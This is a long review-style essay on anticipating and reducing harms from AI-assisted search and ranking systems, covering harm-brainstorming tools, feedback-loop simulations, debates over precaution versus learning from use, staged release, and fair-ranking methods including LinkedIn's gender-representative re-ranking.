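Shah and Bender warn that when an AI answer includes a phone number, the number might be invented or might not match the page the system cites. Even a real number could be useless to the person who calls it. For example, a hospital's page may say "you can reach our advice nurse", where only the context shows that "you" means the hospital's patients. If a model repeats the sentence without that context, the service appears to be open to everyone.

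This last problem is the scenario's most useful finding, because an ordinary accuracy test would miss it. A tester who checked the number against the hospital's website would mark the answer correct. The scenario also suggests remedies to try before launch, such as asking for the caller's insurer or listing several numbers, each labelled with its organisation.

The comparison is somewhat unfair because it sets a skilled librarian against a careless machine. Shah and Bender thought a conversational system would need "science-fiction level advances" to replace the librarian. That forecast needs to be checked against the later record of AI search, but the scenario doesn't depend on it. Even a system that can ask about insurance will do so reliably only if somebody has designed and tested it to.

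Shah and Bender also describe other losses. Someone looking for help to avoid eviction needs to see the range of government offices, charities and predatory firms that offer it, and a single blended answer hides that range. Someone choosing a mattress may not know her criteria until she has looked at several. Shah and Bender accept that conversation can work well for finding a known item, but even then a confident wrong answer about mixing alcohol with a painkiller would be dangerous.

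Shah and Bender make two sets of proposals. The first, which they call guardrails, assumes that companies will release these systems anyway. They want companies to tell users about a system's limitations, the sources and data behind it, the commercial interests that shape its results, the biases it may amplify, and what people can do when they find an example of bias. They also want better documentation, clearer interfaces and regulation to support this.

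These guardrails would help the woman looking for a nurse very little, because a notice that answers may be wrong wouldn't alert her that her insurer matters. The second proposal, an alternative design, would help her more. The system would first try to identify her task and context, partly through dialogue with her, and would retain that information from one exchange to the next. It would support all 16 strategies and let people move between them, either in one system or in a set of tools with clear hand-offs. It would display sources prominently and help people get better at judging them.

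Shah and Bender also call for democratic governance and want the system to be free of economic structures that make money from concepts such as identity terms. A product team can add a question about insurance, but it can't introduce a new form of ownership. Their alternative design therefore starts with a list of features, but its later demands are close to Mitra's agenda-setting.

### Language models that propose harms

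Writing scenarios by hand takes time and depends on who takes part, so several groups have used language models to produce them in bulk. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short description of a planned system and a list of ways it could go wrong, such as false alarms and missed cases. A language model suggests who could be affected. The tool then writes an unfinished story for each pairing of person and error, in which the reader imagines being that person when the error occurs and says how it could harm them. Crowd workers and the language model GPT-3 complete the stories, and a designer reviews the results.

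Buçinca and colleagues tested this on five systems, used for hiring, loans, disease diagnosis, content moderation and monitoring workplace messages. They collected 4,113 completions and judged only 7% to be nonsense or not a harm. Completions from people and from the model described different harms. For content moderation, each set covered about 13 or 14 types of harm per affected group, and together they covered more than 18. Completions more often concerned representational harm when the moderation system missed abusive posts, and allocative harm when it wrongly flagged someone.

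Nine professionals who work on or study the responsible use of AI brainstormed harms themselves and then looked through the tool's output. All nine found plausible harms they thought they would have missed. One had forgotten the human moderators, despite knowing how stressful their work is. But some worried that teams would copy the output into a form without thinking, or would review hundreds of examples instead of coming up with their own.

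The tool's main limitation for search is that it covers only harms from errors. It could help identify people whom an AI answer misinforms, but its grid has no cell for a publisher who loses visitors because the answer is correct.

*Farsight* (2024) presents a tool that checks instructions for a language model while someone is writing them. It compares the instructions with more than 3,000 news reports of AI failures, using lists of numbers that represent each text's meaning, and shows a warning when many of the reports are similar. The user can then open a diagram in which a language model suggests uses of the product, people affected by each use, and harms to them. The user can edit, delete or add to these suggestions.

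Farsight's developers tested it with 42 Google employees. Each participant spent ten minutes listing harms of an email summariser, then used one of three aids on a system for detecting toxic text, and finally listed harms of an article summariser without help. The aids were Farsight, a simpler version without its diagram, and a written guide that combined a Microsoft worksheet with Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy. On average, participants who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first. Those who had used the simpler version listed 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide listed 0.14 fewer.

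Before using an aid, most participants started by thinking about how the software might fail. After using any of the three, more of them started with who would use it and for what, and more considered people who would never use it themselves.

It is less clear whether the additional harms were important. Seven raters, four of them authors of the paper, divided up the harms so that three people scored each one for likelihood and severity. The average scores didn't change significantly, but the raters barely agreed with each other. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because the ratings were so noisy, the study provides little evidence about the quality of the harms, though it does show that people listed more of them.

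Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people to test whether AI could help groups identify a product's risks, using GPT-4.1 to offer hints, sort ideas and find real incidents. For a chatbot companion, teams with AI help recorded 96 risks and those without it 80, and outside raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks more plausible, likely and severe. For a system that allocates kidneys for transplant, the numbers were 46 and 42. The raters judged the AI-assisted teams' risks more specific to that use, but not more plausible, likely or severe, and they judged those teams' remedies more effective. There were only as many workshops as combinations of product, method and AI help, so one inventive team could have affected the result.

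The researchers noticed that people thought of more systemic and long-term risks, while the AI mostly suggested weaknesses of the model. For search, the AI would then identify the risk of wrong answers more easily than the risk of damage to publishers. The researchers also report that teams that had AI help when considering the chatbot became less anxious about it and more willing to recommend it to a friend. They present this as a benefit, but an exercise meant to find dangers could also reassure people too much.

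The models in all three studies are old, and newer ones probably make better suggestions. Newer models may still reproduce biases from their training data in the harms they suggest, a concern that *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises. Better models also don't reduce the work of reviewing suggestions, since they can produce a long list even faster.

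### Simulating the feedback loop

Some harms appear only after a recommender system has spent time learning from behaviour it influenced. Researchers call this feedback algorithmic confounding. Designers can't observe it before launch, but they can simulate it with artificial users.

Chaney and colleagues simulated a recommender and its users in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). *T-RECS* (2021), which introduces software for such simulations, describes their model. Each artificial user has a true utility for every item, meaning how much she would benefit from it, but knows this only imperfectly. At every step, the recommender shows her a list of the items it predicts she will value most, with some other items mixed in at random. She chooses one, influenced by what she knows of its value and by its position in the list.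 The researchers compare a version in which they retrain the recommender on all users' choices after each step with one in which they train it only once. The difference shows the effect of the feedback loop.

They found that the loop made users' behaviour more alike than it would have been if everyone had received the recommendations that best matched their real preferences, without a corresponding benefit to users. Behaviour can converge in this way because two people with different tastes may both pick the item at the top of the list. The recommender treats those choices as evidence that they like the same things, and next time shows them lists that are more alike.

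A designer can use such a model to compare ranking rules before exposing anyone to them. But the result depends on what she assumes about people, and *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) warns that modelling choices strongly affect the outcome. The result also depends on what she measures. Earlier research reviewed in that paper found that recommenders can broaden what each person explores while concentrating demand overall. Suppose three readers each read one book, all different, and a recommender persuades each of them to read the same two bestsellers as well. Each reader now reads three books, but the two bestsellers account for six of the nine readings. A team that measured only individual variety would report an improvement and miss the concentration of demand.

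More recent simulations replace the simple artificial users with language models. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona, a memory and the ability to reflect on what it has seen. It then compares how narrow the selection becomes under traditional recommenders and under ones that generate their recommendations. These agents can respond to the content of an item, which Chaney's simulated users could not. But *PersonaAct* (2026) points out that agents working only from text miss the images and sounds that hold people's attention in short videos.

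*EchoTrace* (2026) describes a way to keep the simulation closer to real behaviour. The researchers divide a record of people's real activity into periods. In each period, they make recommendations only to people who were active then, and replace a chosen share of those people's activity with recommended items. If someone made ten choices and the share is 30%, the new record would contain about three recommended items and seven real choices. The researchers can raise the share to see what happens as recommendations produce more of the data.

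This keeps the amount of activity realistic, but it doesn't show whether the person would have accepted those three items. Simulated users in general have the same problem, because an agent that reproduces past behaviour well may still react differently from a person to an untried design. Simulation is therefore better at showing that a loop could cause a harm, and which changes might weaken it, than at predicting how large the harm will be.

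### From a list of harms to a different design

There is much less evidence that teams change their designs than that they list more harms. Farsight's test participants did suggest changes to the toxic text detector: letting people appeal when a platform removed their posts, and having a person review the detector's decisions. One said they would reconsider whether the feature was worth developing at all. But the researchers had chosen the feature, so the participants had no deadline or launch at stake. The paper also uses a fictional example, in which a teacher abandons her AI marking tool after using Farsight.

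The workshop teams in Govers and colleagues' study likewise proposed remedies for products they weren't building. Neither study followed a real product through to release, and the tests of AHA! didn't either. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) found that researchers had done little to evaluate even the assessment forms that some governments already require.

Two of the professionals who tried AHA! thought a long list of harms could help persuade executives to take a problem seriously or pay for work on it. Another, whose colleagues have limited resources, wanted help deciding which harms to deal with and which to accept. Buçinca and colleagues were reluctant to automate that decision, because it depends on whose values count. A convincing test of harm-finding tools would give them to some product teams and not to others, and compare what the teams released.

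### Harms that nobody has listed

A common objection to checklists is that they direct attention to harms people already know about. Shelby and colleagues themselves warn that a taxonomy can hinder the imagination it is meant to support. A team that has considered every category may feel it has finished looking for harms.

Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2025) work at Pinterest, a platform for finding and saving images. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, they argue that existing taxonomies of harm don't adequately cover what happens when a company adds a generative model to a recommender. One harm they add is "sanitization", which can occur when a user's input conflicts with the designer's aims or the model's learned tendencies. The system may then ignore or alter a personal characteristic that the user has revealed. For instance, a woman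 who mentions her ethnicity when looking for hairstyles might get results that disregard it. They note that such harms can even result from well-meant efforts to prevent other ones.

Tools that search past incidents can miss harms that nobody has written about. Farsight warns users when their project resembles something already in the news, so it may give no warning of a new kind of harm. BLIP, which *RiskLens* (2026) describes, has the same limitation because it collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles.

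Still, known harms are a reasonable place to start, because many designers don't know them. In an early study for Farsight, none of the six participants without expertise in responsible AI had thought about harms while writing instructions for a model. In the later test, the written guide and its taxonomy didn't clearly narrow people's thinking. Participants listed about as many harms after using the guide as before, and more of them considered indirect effects. However, the researchers didn't count how many harms fell outside the taxonomy, so the objection that it narrows people's thinking remains largely untested.

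Teams can reduce the risk by thinking for themselves first and then using the tool as a second check. Several of the professionals who tried AHA! wanted this order, as did many workshop participants in Govers and colleagues' study. Combining methods also helps, since each tends to miss different things. With a taxonomy, a search team would remember to compare results across social groups, and from the nurse scenario it would learn that a phone number can be correct and still be the wrong answer to a search.

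## The case for learning from use

Guarding against a harm before release takes time and money, and some of the harms a team anticipates would never have happened. Several writers conclude that it is usually better to release a technology, watch what goes wrong and fix it. Most of them had chemicals, nuclear power or nanotechnology in mind, and none wrote mainly about search, so their arguments need some adapting.

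### Saving resources for real dangers

The classic argument comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who contrasts two strategies, anticipation and resilience, in *Searching for Safety* (1988). In anticipation, a central authority tries to predict dangers and prevent them before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unforeseen dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, his example of anticipation is a ban on selling certain drugs, and his example of resilience is an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

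A precaution usually protects against one particular danger, while resilience draws on resources that people can apply to almost any problem. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky list these resources as knowledge, wealth, energy, communication and organisational capacity. A society can't use what it has already spent on imagined dangers to deal with a real one. In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) reports one of Wildavsky's examples, in which small American towns became less safe because lawsuits and liability insurance used up their money.

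The same could happen in a search company. Suppose ten engineers spend six months writing filters to prevent five harms from a new feature, and then a sixth harm occurs. The filters may be useless against it, but a good system for handling complaints and a few engineers with time to spare would help.

Wildavsky also argues that the same things bring both safety and danger, so preventing a harm often means losing a benefit. An AI answer that misleads one patient may help another understand a diagnosis, so delaying AI answers to protect the first patient would also withhold that help from the second. He therefore opposes "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything until they know it is harmless, and wants people to judge a technology by its net benefit.

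According to Short, Wildavsky still prefers anticipation when people can predict a change well and also know what to do about it. If they have only one of these kinds of knowledge, he thinks precautions may do more harm than good. Some harms of search meet both conditions. A company that has found too few women in its image results can expect the same from a new model trained on the same clicks, and it knows how to check for the problem by counting the pictures. Wildavsky was also mainly criticising slow, centralised regulation, which is very different from a product team spending a week testing its own feature.

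Wildavsky's evidence is that societies which took risks grew richer, and that people in rich societies live longer. In a sympathetic review, Martin Katzman (1988) agrees that this holds on average but doubts that a little more wealth always brings a little more safety, noting that people in Utah lived longer than people in wealthier Nevada. Short adds that scientists discovered many hazards through careful monitoring, and that some of this monitoring might not have existed if governments had been as passive as Wildavsky wished. Search companies also need monitoring, since they can't learn from harms they have no means of noticing. Life expectancy is also a poor guide to harms like demeaning search results.

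### Futures that may never arrive

Attention, like money, is limited. In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) criticises ethicists for devoting theirs to technologies that may never exist. He was writing about nanotechnology and visions of enhanced human beings. The arguments he attacks start with an "if" (if people could live for ever) and move on to a "then" (then we must settle now who has a right to the treatment). They treat a remote possibility as a problem that demands an immediate response.

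One of Nordmann's examples is a set of draft minutes from a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could spell out words at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and at 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, a few years later. According to the draft, patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at this rate. Nordmann replies that faster spelling isn't a step towards transmitting thoughts. He adds that doctors were already using electrodes to change patients' moods, and that this deserved more attention from ethicists.

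The same criticism applies to the consequences in the outer rings of a Futures Wheel, such as the council that no local paper reports on. A team that spends its only meeting discussing the council may never check phone numbers.

Nordmann's objection counts against the most speculative kinds of anticipation, but he doesn't argue for releasing first and correcting later. He accepts forecasts of global warming because they extend a well-founded trend and don't assume a breakthrough. He also wants people to question the visions behind already-funded research by asking how credible they are and which acknowledged problems they would solve. Shah and Bender did much the same with Google's proposals for search. His objection therefore supports looking closely at a feature that a company is about to launch.

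It is also hard to tell in advance which futures are incredible. One of Nordmann's examples was the idea that people should prepare for human-level machine intelligence by 2050 because nobody could rule it out. That prospect no longer looks remote now that computers write software and prove mathematical conjectures. Even an unlikely harm can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough.

### Innovation without permission

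Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) builds on Wildavsky's ideas to argue that governments should allow new technologies and business models by default and deal with problems if any develop. Anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance would have to make a compelling case that it will cause serious harm. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which he says makes inventors prove that their products are harmless. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) extends the argument to AI and says precaution treats innovation as "guilty until proven innocent".

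This is a demanding version of the precautionary principle. Wildavsky and Wildavsky, who also dislike the principle, quote a milder version that San Francisco adopted in 2003. Under that version, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone protective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible.

Thierer's best argument is about opportunity cost, the benefits people give up when they choose one course over another. He writes that commercial use of the internet was illegal until 1989, and that the people behind that restriction probably couldn't imagine what it was preventing. Once the network opened to business, online shops, blogs and sophisticated search engines followed. Public debate will tend to give too little weight to the benefits lost through caution, because people can complain about a product that harms them but won't notice the absence of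 a search engine that was never built.

The example is one-sided, because the same freedom allowed a company to advertise arrest records beside the names of people who had never been arrested. Thierer also asks for evidence of "actual, not merely hypothetical, harm" before policymakers restrict a technology. Every harm is hypothetical before release, so this standard would leave little room for his exception for serious harm.

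Thierer's argument is also about whether companies need a government's permission, which is a separate question from how carefully they should work. A search company can test a feature for a year without asking any official. Thierer says that a wise ethical principle doesn't always make a wise law, so his readers can oppose compulsory testing and still think a responsible company would test its features.

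### Making mistakes easy to correct

David Collingridge, whose dilemma both camps cite, thought that people developing a new technology should choose options that are easy to correct. As the philosopher Marvin Croy explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996), Collingridge believed that developers decide in ignorance, unable even to list everything that might happen, and he didn't expect better forecasting to help. An option is easy to correct if developers can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the mistake does little damage in the meantime, and they can fix it at little expense.

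According to *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018), Collingridge advised choosing projects with low fixed costs, which people can abandon without losing much, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. He also wanted society to keep several technologies available and to keep monitoring those already in wide use. His studies of projects such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle suggested that large scale and long lead times make mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

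This advice suits ranking software better than it suits a power station, because a company can release software in stages. It gives a new version to a small random group and compares their results with those of a group still using the old version, a method called an A/B test. It might start with 1% of users, check that errors and complaints stay within limits set beforehand, and then expand to 5%, 25% and finally everyone. At the 1% stage, a wrong phone number that would have reached a million people reaches only ten thousand.

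A company can also build an off switch for each class of query, such as medicine, elections or people's names. If AI answers to medical questions prove dangerous, an engineer can turn them off and show only links, without affecting searches for recipes. The switch depends on software that sorts queries correctly, which may not recognise "can I take these together?" as a medical question.

Rollback means returning everyone to the previous version. The company has to keep the old model and enough computers to run it. It also has to record which version each click came from, because retraining the old model on clicks from the new ranking may give it the faults engineers are trying to remove.

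A more ambitious option is to let users choose between several competing rankers, perhaps with different owners, that search the same index. Users could leave a ranker that gave degrading results, and differences between rankers would make some faults easier to spot. Wildavsky valued such redundancy, provided the backups fail independently, but rankers that depend on one company's language model could all make the same mistake at once.

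All this costs money, as Collingridge accepted. Croy thinks the expense weakens Collingridge's case, because a developer deciding how much flexibility to buy must estimate how serious the mistakes will be and what it will cost to look for them. If nobody in 1908 could foresee that cars would pollute the air, nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution either. Similarly, a search team that has never thought about publishers won't measure how many visitors publishers get during a staged release.

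Croy concludes that people need some ability to predict a technology's effects, and that they usually have it. He contrasts the car of 1908 with the electric car of 1990, whose effects were much easier to forecast. Most new search features are more like the electric car, because engineers have decades of experience with earlier features. He also softens Collingridge's advice, asking only that developers include some easily corrected options among those they pursue.

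### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple formula shows why the speed of repair matters so much. Acting early pays when

C < p × e × (D × T + R)

Here C is the cost of the precaution, p is the chance of the harm, and e is the chance that the precaution works. D is the damage per month, T is the number of months until repair, and R is the cost of the repair.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let C = 2, p = 0.2, e = 0.5, D = 1 and R = 6, with all costs in millions of pounds. The precaution has a 10% chance of making a difference, since the harm has to occur and the precaution has to work. If repair takes 12 months, the harm costs 18 and the precaution is worth 10% of that, or 1.8, which is less than its price of 2, so waiting is better. If repair takes 24 months, the harm costs 30 and the precaution is worth 3, so acting early is better. The break-even point is 14 months, but it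 changes a lot with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Acting early pays if repair takes longer than |
|---|---|
| No change | 14 months |
| The precaution works 90% of the time, not 50% | About 5 months |
| The chance of harm is 10%, not 20% | 34 months |
| The company counts only a tenth of the monthly damage | 140 months |

Staged release and rollback strengthen the case for waiting because they reduce D and T. If a company can notice and remove a fault within a day, a precaution against it prevents very little damage.

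The last row of the table concerns who bears the damage. The formula adds up everyone's losses, but a company that pays for the precaution and the repair may ignore most of the harm to other people. If it does, its own calculation favors waiting unless repair would take more than 140 months, even though acting early is better overall once repair would take more than 14 months. Adding up losses also treats a trivial annoyance to millions of people as equal to the ruin of a few.

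The formula assumes that the damage stops when the company fixes the problem. Someone who lost a job because of an arrest advert doesn't get it back when the advertiser changes the wording, and a newspaper that has closed won't reopen when a search engine starts sending it readers again. The figures therefore understate the case for acting early when harm is irreversible.

The calculation also omits the value of what a company learns from a release, which would favour waiting. The company may find that the harm it feared never happens, or that people use the feature in unexpected ways, and it can apply that knowledge to its next product. Collingridge would object more fundamentally that nobody can know p for a new technology, and that the calculation leaves out any harm nobody has imagined.

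### Errors that are hidden, unbearable or permanent

People can learn by trial and error only if they notice the errors. Sweeney discovered the arrest adverts because a search for her own name showed one, and click counts would not have revealed the problem. Staged release can hide harm, especially ecosystem harm. Suppose AI answers reduce clicks on links by 40%, and the company tries them on 5% of its users. Publishers lose about 2% of their search visitors, which they could mistake for a slow week. The company's A/B test won't reveal the effect on journalism either, because both groups of users search the same web and lose the same newspapers if any close.

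Heavy use doesn't prove that a system is successful. Genus and Stirling describe what Collingridge called the hedging circle, in which energy planners expected demand to grow and built more supply, consumers adjusted to it, and demand grew. A search company that puts AI answers at the top of the page because it expects people to want them could see its expectation confirmed in the same way.

People also have to be able to survive and undo the errors. Wildavsky accepted this condition for whole societies. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) write that when a slight error could spread and cause a catastrophe, people need to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. Few search errors threaten a society, but a wrong answer about mixing medicines can permanently harm someone who follows it, even if the search engine is later corrected.

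Wildavsky's theory is least convincing on the question of who bears the losses. He holds that a whole system stays safe because its parts take risks and sometimes fail. Short objects that this ignores fairness, since vague promises of benefits are unlikely to reassure people who may suffer from others' errors. Katzman observes that the public is least willing to accept technologies whose costs fall on a few unlucky victims, and suggests that compensation might help. He is therefore surprised that Wildavsky attacks the American system of injury lawsuits, which spreads such losses.

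People in an A/B test of a search engine usually don't know it is happening, whereas an entrepreneur who risks her savings has chosen to do so, and people in a medical trial normally consent first. Even if accepting the terms of service counts as consent, the people named in adverts and the publishers who lose visitors may never have used the product.

A defender of A/B tests can answer that nobody consented to the old ranking either, and it may be worse than the new one. Asking permission for every small change would also send users many requests they wouldn't read. These are fair arguments for testing a slightly different order of links, but weaker ones for testing medical advice on people who don't know they are in a test.

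Collingridge offered a partial answer in his later work. He thought learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, each with a veto. He didn't explain how to decide which groups should count, and giving every group a veto could stop almost any change. But a limited version is possible in search, where publishers, for instance, could have the right to keep their pages out of AI answers without disappearing from the list of links.

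## Reducing harm in an existing ranking system

The most developed method for repairing mistakes in an existing ranking system is fair ranking, which tries to give each person or item in a list a just share of attention.

### From a small gap in relevance to a large gap in attention

Fair-ranking researchers need a number for the attention that each place in a list attracts. A common choice is

exposure = 1 / log2(1 + position)

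First place has an exposure of 1, second place 0.63, third place 0.50 and sixth place 0.36. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of ranking quality, uses the same weights. In its simplest form, DCG is the sum of each item's relevance multiplied by the weight of its position.

*Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (Singh and Joachims, 2018) illustrates the problem with a website that ranks job candidates for employers. Suppose six people match a search for a software engineer. The three in group A have relevance scores of 0.82, 0.81 and 0.80, and the three in group B have scores of 0.79, 0.78 and 0.77. A score of 0.82 means that 82% of the employers who make this search would find the candidate suitable.

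If the website sorts the candidates by relevance, group A takes the top three places. Its members get an average exposure of 0.71, compared with 0.39 for group B. Group A therefore gets about 80% more exposure, although its average relevance is only 0.03 (about 4%) higher. Singh and Joachims note that this gap in relevance might exist only because 3% of employers are prejudiced against group B.

The position weights are themselves an assumption. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021), which describes a shared test for research systems, instead uses a model in which readers may stop once they find a satisfactory result. Third place is then worth less if the first two results are good. According to *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022), designers may not be able to estimate exposure reliably for every possible ranking. A ranking that is fair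 by the formula may therefore be unfair on a real page.

### Taking turns at the top

*Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) proposes that everyone in a ranking should receive attention in proportion to their relevance. No single list of the six candidates can achieve this, because people who are almost equally relevant can't share first place. The paper therefore tries to balance attention over a series of rankings.

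Their algorithm tracks how much relevance and attention each candidate accumulates across searches. In the sorted list, the top candidate has 17% of the total relevance but receives 30% of the attention. The bottom candidate has 16% of the relevance and receives 11% of the attention. For the next search, the algorithm looks for the order that brings each candidate's accumulated attention closest to their accumulated relevance, which here is the reverse of the first order. Over many searches, average exposure would settle at about 0.56 for group A and 0.54 for group B, the same 4% difference as in their relevance.

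Average DCG would fall by about 0.7%. Engineers can also set a minimum DCG for each ranking, such as 95% of the sorted list's. That minimum would make no difference here, since even the reversed list keeps about 98% of the original DCG. It matters when candidates differ widely in relevance. In one of Biega and colleagues' simulations, relevance fell steeply from one person to the next, and any minimum of 50% or more forced the algorithm back to the sorted order.

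They also tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' ratings as relevance. They repeated the same ranking 20,000 times and assumed that only the first listing received attention. When they always sorted by rating, unfairness grew steadily. When they let the method choose any order, unfairness fell back almost to zero each time every listing had been ranked first. Because the attention was simulated, the test shows that the method can reduce unfairness as they measured it, but doesn't show whether more hosts would find guests.

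Taking turns at the top also works only if each person appears in enough rankings. In another test, on answers from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, each person appeared in relatively few rankings, so balancing the attention they received took longer. A job candidate who appears in only five searches before her savings run out may never reach the top.

### Shuffling candidates of the same grade

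In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) randomize rankings instead of tracking exposure over time. Their system can return results in a different order each time it receives the same query, and an item's expected exposure is its average exposure over those orders. Their rule of equal expected exposure requires this average to be the same for all items with the same relevance grade.

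A grade is a coarse label such as "good match". If all six candidates have this grade, the system shuffles them for every search. Each candidate then has an expected exposure of 0.55, and average DCG falls by about 0.8%.

The result depends heavily on where the boundaries between grades are set. If "good match" starts at 0.80, all of group A falls in the higher grade and all of group B in the lower one, so shuffling within each grade leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. If every score counts as its own grade, the rule doesn't change the ranking.

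| Rule | Average exposure of A | Average exposure of B | Loss of DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 0.71 | 0.39 | None |
| Equity of attention | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.7% |
| Equal expected exposure, one grade | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.8% |
| Equal expected exposure, new grade at 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.2% |

Diaz and colleagues apply their rule to each information need separately because they see a risk in keeping a single tally of attention across different searches. A candidate who gets too little attention in searches for software engineers might be compensated in searches for accountants, where she is less suitable. Biega and colleagues' quality floor limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

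Engineers can also add randomness to a system that produces only scores. One method fills first place by lottery, with each item's chance proportional to its score, then fills each later place the same way from the remaining items. The top candidate in the example would take first place in about 17% of searches and the bottom one in about 16%. Raising every score to a higher power before the draw brings the results closer to a list sorted by score. In Diaz and colleagues' tests, this method gave a better trade-off between relevance and equality than swapping random pairs of items.

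An employer who repeats a search may be puzzled if the candidates appear in a new order. Singh and Joachims suggest using a code based on the user's identity to choose the order, so that it varies between employers but stays the same for each one.

These remedies reduce ranking quality only slightly in the example because the candidates are nearly equal. Singh and Joachims also consider a case in which group B's scores are only 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Giving both groups the same average exposure in that case would reduce DCG by more than a fifth. Equity of attention would instead keep group A in the top three places every time, since even those places give its members less than their proportional share of attention.

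### LinkedIn's re-ranking of candidates

The best-documented use of fair ranking in a commercial product is at LinkedIn, where recruiters search among hundreds of millions of people. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company changed these searches to make the results representative by gender.

For each search, the system finds everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria and calculates the share of each gender among them. A machine-learning model scores the candidates, and a separate program then fills the list from the top. If 40% of the people who qualify are women, at least two of the first five places and four of the first ten should go to women. Whenever a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the program picks that gender's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise, it picks the highest-scoring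 remaining candidate from any gender that hasn't reached its maximum.

For the six candidates in the example, this rule alternates between the groups, starting with A. Average exposure becomes 0.63 for group A and 0.47 for group B, and DCG falls by less than 0.2%. Group A still gets about a third more attention because LinkedIn's rule counts places in the list, not the attention each one receives.

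LinkedIn tested the program for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters, half of whom still saw the old ranking. Geyik and colleagues counted a search as representative if no gender fell below its minimum at any point in the list. The share of representative searches rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the most under-represented gender's share of its expected places rose from roughly 77% to about 99%. The number of messages recruiters sent and the number candidates accepted didn't change significantly. LinkedIn then gave the new ranking to all its recruiters.

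This is strong evidence that a company can change who appears near the top without losing business. The evidence that women gained opportunities is weaker, because the published results include the total number of messages but not how many went to women or who was hired. The target also comes from the recruiter's criteria, so if an employer requires ten years of unbroken experience and this excludes many women, a representative list will exclude them too.

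Geyik and colleagues chose to correct the finished ranking instead of the training data or the model. A separate program makes the correction and works with any model, so engineers don't have to redesign it when the model changes. It also runs after business rules, such as one that removes candidates who already work at the recruiter's company, so it corrects any imbalance those rules introduce.

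### Other deployed changes

Pinterest has used a related approach for images. *Representation Online Matters* (2023) describes how the company diversified the skin tones in its search results, its related products and the first feed that new users see. The system estimates skin tone from the image, so it doesn't need data on the racial identity of the person shown. It balances variety in skin tone against the usefulness of the results and the user's other interests.

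*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) suggests that human judgement can also make a ranking fairer. Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, search more than 180,000 CVs with names, photos and gender hidden. Since 2023, a recommender system has also given them a list of candidates, which they can ignore. The study used data on 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025 to compare how often the system or the recruiter selected qualified women and qualified men.

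The recommender's lists were less fair by gender than the lists of candidates recruiters found themselves. The fairest results came when recruiters looked at the recommendations first and then searched for more people. But recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, partly based on the job's industry and how difficult it seemed, so differences between jobs may explain part of the result. LinkedIn avoided this problem by assigning recruiters at random.

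### Demoting, explaining and withholding

Fair ranking suits items that compete for attention and have a reasonable claim to it. Engineers have other options for results that are harmful in themselves.

Engineers can demote an item by multiplying its score by a number below 1, as YouTube and Facebook have done with some kinds of content. The effect depends on the scores of the other items in the list. A 10% demotion would lower the top candidate's score from 0.82 to about 0.74, which would move her from first place to sixth and reduce her exposure by 64%. If the other candidates had scored 0.50, the same demotion would have left her in first place. Engineers therefore need to test a demotion on real lists.

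A company can add context to results without changing their order. Its search engine might label an old article with its date, or explain the history behind a set of images, as Mitra suggests for the query "CEO". The company doesn't have to decide which item deserves less attention, but people may ignore the explanation.

A company can also turn off a feature for some queries. This is useful when no ordering of the output would be acceptable, such as when a search box suggests crimes after a private person's name. Users also lose the feature's helpful output for those queries, so turning it off works best where most of the output is harmful or a single error could do serious harm.

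### Crude groups and sensitive data

Many fair-ranking methods sort people into a few groups. Mitra, drawing on work by Hanna and colleagues, objects that race and gender are social categories with several dimensions, and that groups with different histories of mistreatment aren't interchangeable. LinkedIn's rule, for example, treats a shortage of men the same as a shortage of women. Finer categories create technical problems, since combining three genders with three age bands already gives nine groups. Geyik and colleagues proved that the simple program LinkedIn uses can always meet its minimums with up to three groups, but can fail with four or more.

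Supporters can reply that neither equity of attention nor equal expected exposure requires group labels. Biega and colleagues point out that if each person gets attention in proportion to relevance, each group will too. But this is fair only if the relevance scores are fair. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) notes that researchers often use relevance as a stand-in for "worthiness" without defining what makes someone worthy of attention. If prejudiced employers have lowered group B's scores, an individual rule will preserve that effect, and a company will need information about groups to discover it.

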